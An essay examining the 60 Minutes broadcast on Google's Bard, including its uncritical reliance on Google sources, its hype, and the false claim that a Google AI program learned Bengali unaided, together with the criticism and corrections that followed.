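Critics called the broadcast uncritical, overhyped and dishonest. These charges need different kinds of evidence.

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes AI reporting that relies on industry sources and takes their claims "at face value". This suggests that a report is uncritical if it passes on an interested party's claim without checking it or putting it to anyone who has no stake in it. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) defines hype as grand language (revolutions, breakthroughs, superlatives) at a time of rising media attention. A false statement is an error if the speaker believes it and disinformation if the speaker spreads it in order to mislead. The words can be identical, so telling the two apart takes evidence of what the speaker knew.

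Hype is the easiest charge to establish. Pelley opened by suggesting that AI might transform civilisation as "fire, agriculture and electricity" had. In their study of newspaper coverage of AI, which they found surged in 2023, Vicsek and colleagues illustrate hype with comparisons to fire and electricity. Pelley also credited Bard with "breathtaking insight into the mystery of faith" and said it appeared to possess "the sum of human knowledge". In the newspapers studied, such language usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. In the CBS report, Pelley supplied most of it as narrator, and Google's staff were often more restrained than he was.

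### What CBS checked

Pelley interviewed six named people, all of whom worked for Google: Pichai, Manyika, Sissie Hsiao, Raia Hadsell, Demis Hassabis and Vincent Vanhoucke. No outside researcher appeared. The narration mentioned unnamed "critics" who thought the rush to AI was too fast, and a few unnamed employees who had quit because Google was moving either too slowly or too quickly.

CBS did some real checking. Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay and recommended five books. Days later, Pelley's team looked for the books and found that none existed. AIwire gives one of the titles, "The Inflation Wars: A Modern History", which Bard had attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist who has written about inflation. An invented book credited to a real expert is easy to believe, so this was a useful warning to viewers.

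Pelley also asked about lost jobs, disinformation and whether Bard was safe. When Bard wrote that it helps people "because it makes me happy", he asked Manyika whether such machines were sentient. Manyika said they were not and that "there's nobody there". He explained that the machines had learned from books and novels by people with feelings, so it was no surprise that their output sometimes looked as if somebody were behind it.

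Some viewers came away with a very different impression from Bender's. Fordyce and Murray (2023) wrote in *Fortune*'s newsletter that Pichai had tried to take the high road by being open about the technology's shortcomings. Their title, *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, shows that they also thought this was public relations. The admission did Google little harm, since Pichai added that all models have the same problem.

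The table shows how the broadcast treated some of the claims in it, going by CBS News' transcript.

| Claim | Where it came from | What CBS did on air |
|---|---|---|
| Five books on inflation exist | Bard's output | Looked for them and found none |
| Helping people makes Bard happy | Bard's output | Asked Manyika, who said the machines are not sentient |
| A program adapted to a language it was not trained to know | Pelley's narration | Nothing |
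| The program can translate "all of Bengali" | Manyika | Nothing |
| AI will change the definition of more than two-thirds of jobs | Manyika | Nothing |
| Bard is safe in its limited release | Pichai | Reported his reasons and asked nobody else |

CBS was sceptical of what Bard wrote but much less so of what Google's staff said. It also seems to have been careless with its own technical claims. Pelley said Bard's microchips were "more than 100-thousand times faster than the human brain", but the figure in the companion article on CBS News' website is 100 times. At least one figure is wrong, and CBS did not explain in either version what "faster" means.

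One sentence saying that Google had trained PaLM on some Bengali text would have fixed the Bengali story. The report gave this kind of explanation in its passage about robot football. Pelley said that humans had not programmed the robots to play and that "they learned the game by themselves", which sounds much like the Bengali claim. But he went on to explain that engineers had used motion capture to teach the program to move like a human and had told it the object was to score, and that it then spent about two weeks testing moves. Viewers could see what people had contributed and what the program had worked out.

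The football may also help explain the mistake. DeepMind's robots and its chess program, AlphaZero, improve by playing repeatedly, so they can find tactics nobody showed them. A language model like PaLM learns from text people have written. A reporter who had just watched machines teach themselves football could easily have assumed that a machine might teach itself Bengali the same way. This is a guess, but it fits the narration, which applied "self-taught" and "self-learning" to both kinds of system.

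CBS could have checked the claim quickly. Margaret Mitchell found the relevant datasheet within a day of the broadcast, in a paper Google had published a year earlier. Other claims about AI are much harder to check. Loewinger's *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 report for the radio programme *On the Media*, describes OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. About a year after that claim, a researcher at MIT put the score at the 48th percentile against a more suitable comparison group.

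So the report was uncritical about Google's technical claims, including the one that mattered most here, though it was not uncritical throughout.

### How it compares with other coverage

In Loewinger's report, the technology writer Paris Marx picks out this broadcast as an example of a fawning interview with a technology executive, in which the reporter does not push back. Research on newspapers suggests that the choice of interviewees matters, too. Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022:

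| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This doesn't prove that calling an outsider makes a story more critical, because a reporter who plans a friendly product story may not bother to call one. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves, as they did in the 21% of single-interest articles that were mainly about costs. Pelley did some of this with the invented books. But reporters can only supply criticism that occurs to them, and nothing in the broadcast suggests that anyone at CBS doubted the Bengali story. A former employee might have doubted it. In the same study, 56% of the articles that cited former employees were mainly about costs, compared with 37% of all articles,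 and Mitchell had worked on AI at Google.

News coverage often relies heavily on industry sources. Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British coverage in which a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. All six of CBS's sources came from industry, which is extreme by that standard, though a report from inside one company will naturally quote its staff.

It is less clear that hype is common. Vicsek and colleagues found that most articles contained none, and that disappointment with AI was more prominent. Their study ends before ChatGPT's release, but the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by Magalhães and Smit on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. That period includes the broadcast. Magalhães and Smit dispute that journalists systematically hyped AI. They criticize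 newspapers for presenting it as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of large technology companies. CBS's report also ended by presenting AI as inevitable, with competition "propelling humanity into the future ready or not" and Pichai saying that society needed to adapt.

More recent studies also find that coverage of AI varies a good deal. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds North American news more negative about AI than news from other regions. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive, more than it classed as negative. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 and finds that language attributing human-like thought to AI was not dominant and varied more between outlets than between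 regions. CBS's wording therefore looks like an editorial choice that other newsrooms often did not make.

Coverage can be positive in tone and still check the claims it reports, however, and there is less sign that checking has improved. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* (2026), the researcher Felix Simon says reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, says follow-up reporting is missing.

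Pelley returned to the subject later in 2023 with a guest who was free to criticise the industry. University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* describes his interview with Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor there. Hinton had left Google that spring and was warning that language models could threaten human existence. The interview did not satisfy everyone. Downes writes in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that the AI critic Gary Marcus responded by adding his own answers to the transcript, as though he had been on a panel with Hinton. Although Hinton was now independent of Google, he was not sceptical about how powerful the technology was.

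### The "black box" exchange

Pelley's hardest question came just after the Bengali story, when he put it to Pichai that Google had released a system it did not fully understand. The challenge rests on three premises, the last of which he left unsaid:

1. Google does not fully understand how its system works.
2. Google has released the system to the public.
3. A company should not release a system that it does not fully understand.

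Pichai had just conceded the first premise, and the second was obvious. His reply about the human mind answers the question only if it counts against the third. The argument would be that people live and work with other people, whose minds nobody fully understands, so a lack of full understanding can't be a decisive objection to Bard.

One difference between human minds and Bard, as Bender objected, is that companies do not release human minds. People also have long experience of one another, and the law can hold a person responsible for what they do. It cannot hold Bard responsible, so the responsibility has to fall on Google.

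Pichai could have made a better argument, because the third premise is too strict. Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics work, but doctors can use them responsibly because trials and long records show what the drugs do to patients. Similarly, a company might reasonably release a system it does not fully understand if it has tested the system well enough. Pichai had said something similar earlier, when he explained that Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment, was holding back more advanced versions for testing, and wanted user feedback to help it build better safeguards. Pelley could then have asked whether the testing was adequate, given that Bard had just invented five books and that collecting user feedback leaves part of the testing to the public. Instead, the broadcast moved on to Bard's short story.

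In the blog post quoted by Fox News, Bender wrote that reporters should "PUSH BACK" when someone promoting AI says that we don't understand humans either. She added that anyone who says this is trying to evade accountability or to sell the system as a "mysterious, magical, autonomous being". She does not consider that Pichai may simply have given a poor answer to a difficult question. But her argument about accountability does not depend on his motive, since viewers who accept the comparison with humans may forget to ask why Google released Bard.

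### Two kinds of ignorance

The broadcast also blurred the line between what Google knew about PaLM and what it did not understand. Whether PaLM had seen Bengali was already known, because Google had counted the languages in its training data and published the result. When Pichai said that "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong", he was talking about the calculations inside the model. Google's researchers could see all 540 billion of PaLM's parameters but could not say what most of them did. Pichai was right about that, and right to add that understanding was improving. By placing his answer straight after the Bengali story, CBS made an ordinary fact about the training data look like something Google could not explain.

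Researchers have since learned more about how models handle several languages. In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features, or internal patterns that stand for concepts, contributed to the answer. Features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym instead, in the right language each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

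Such shared concepts would help to explain how a model with little Bengali text could use in Bengali what it had learned in English. But the researchers did not study PaLM or Bengali, and they said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can now explain more of how these models work than when Pichai spoke of a "black box", but much is still not understood. Even with shared concepts, a model has to learn from Bengali text which Bengali words go with them.

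Google also did not know which training data produce which abilities. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) says that there is no mature science of how a model's training data affect its output. Google could look up how much Bengali was in PaLM's training data, but not how well PaLM would translate the language as a result.

### Whether anyone lied

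Mitchell's charges of lying and disinformation are hard to reconcile with her suspicion that Google's executives did not understand their own system. In a post quoted in The Daily Beast's *60 Minutes Made a Shockingly Wrong Claim About Google’s AI Chatbot Bard*, she added, "What I wrote above is likely news to them."

These remarks can be reconciled. Mitchell also told the executives, sarcastically, to close their eyes to the datasheet. People who avoid finding out something inconvenient are to blame for their ignorance, and can do as much harm as liars. But wilful ignorance is a different charge from disinformation, and she offered no evidence that any particular executive had avoided the datasheet. Her first post was more tentative than the word "lie" suggests, as she ended it by saying that she was "curious what others found".

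The evidence about each speaker is thin:

- Pelley made the false statement. Nothing suggests that he knew it was false, and he had little to gain from a mistake that anyone could expose by reading a public paper.
- Manyika exaggerated when he said "all of Bengali", but he did not say that PaLM had no Bengali in its training data.
- Pichai probably knew that PaLM had learned some Bengali, since he had demonstrated it in 2022 and claimed only that it had seen no translations. There is no evidence that he heard Pelley's narration before it aired.

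Unlike Mitchell, Bender accused Pichai and *60 Minutes* of "working in concert" to promote hype. Their interests did overlap, since Google wanted attention for its technology and CBS wanted a remarkable story, but that overlap would be enough to produce the broadcast without any coordination.

A subtler accusation is "glosslighting", a term from an abstract quoted in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*. It means using a technical term to create the impression its everyday meaning gives, then retreating to a narrow definition when someone objects. Google's reply to BuzzFeed News looks a little like this, because viewers heard that a program had picked up a language by itself, and Google's spokesman then defended the narrower claim that the company had not trained PaLM in certain skills. But it was Pelley who made the broad claim, so the label fits only if Google encouraged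 him to make it, which nobody has shown.

Both organisations' later conduct fell short of lying, but it was worse than the original mistake because by then they had good reason to know about it. By the end of that week, journalists had asked CBS about the criticism, and Google had confirmed that PaLM's training included Bengali. CBS left the sentence in its transcript. Google corrected the record when BuzzFeed News asked, but there is no sign that it asked CBS for a correction.

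### Wording and responsibility

Bender has since developed her complaint about language more systematically. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to words that attribute thought, feeling or communication to software, and to sentences that make software the actor. Such sentences, they argue, hide the people who build and use it. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names part of a program UNDERSTAND, he may persuade people, including himself, that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

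They advise describing what people use a system to do and specifying its inputs and outputs. CBS's sentence about Bengali, "One Google AI program adapted, on its own", doesn't mention any people. To rewrite it with people as the subject, CBS would have had to find out who trained the program and on what text, which would have exposed the mistake.

However, the advice is hard to follow consistently, and breaking it does not always mislead people. Mitchell's own correction said that PaLM would slide into "what it knows of Bengali", which breaks Bender and Inie's rule but is still a good explanation. Pelley's sentence misled people mainly because it made a false claim about the training.

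### Regulation and the Senate testimony

Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties "makes it harder to create appropriate regulation". But such talk might seem to strengthen the case for regulation, since a product its makers don't understand sounds like it needs strict rules. The broadcast ended with Pichai calling for regulations, laws against abuse and international treaties.

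Her claim is more convincing about the kind of regulation people ask for. If a model's abilities come largely from its training data, a regulator can ask for a description of the data, whereas it can do little but wait if abilities appear from nowhere. Mitchell develops this argument in her Senate testimony of September 2024. She criticises companies that say they "cannot predict" how AI will behave and must therefore release it to find out. She argues that many abilities are predictable. For example, a model whose training data include pictures of children can probably generate them. She asks Congress to fund research on how data affect behaviour and to require companies to document their data, with sensitive details going only to independent parties under a confidentiality agreement.

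Direct evidence that news stories affect regulation is harder to find. In Loewinger's report, Marx argues that admiring coverage helped OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, persuade European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. OpenAI did lobby them, but Marx does not show that the coverage helped.

Mitchell returns to the Bengali story on the last page of her testimony, where she writes in a heading that the ability to speak human languages "does not magically emerge". She writes that the media and corporate communications misled the public into believing that an AI system could translate English to Bengali "without ever having seen Bengali". This is fairer than her tweets, because people can mislead others without meaning to. Like the broadcast, it conflates Pelley's claim about the language with Manyika's claim about translation.

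In a footnote, she says only that she is "skeptical" of Google's earlier claim that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English. She could have been firmer, since Briakou and colleagues had reported thousands of probable translation pairs sixteen months earlier.

The two claims show what her documentation proposal could achieve. Google had already documented PaLM's languages. CBS still got them wrong, but the documentation allowed an outsider to refute the broadcast within a day. When Pichai made his claim about the translations in 2022, Google had published no count of them, and the claim stood for a year until researchers with access to the data checked it.
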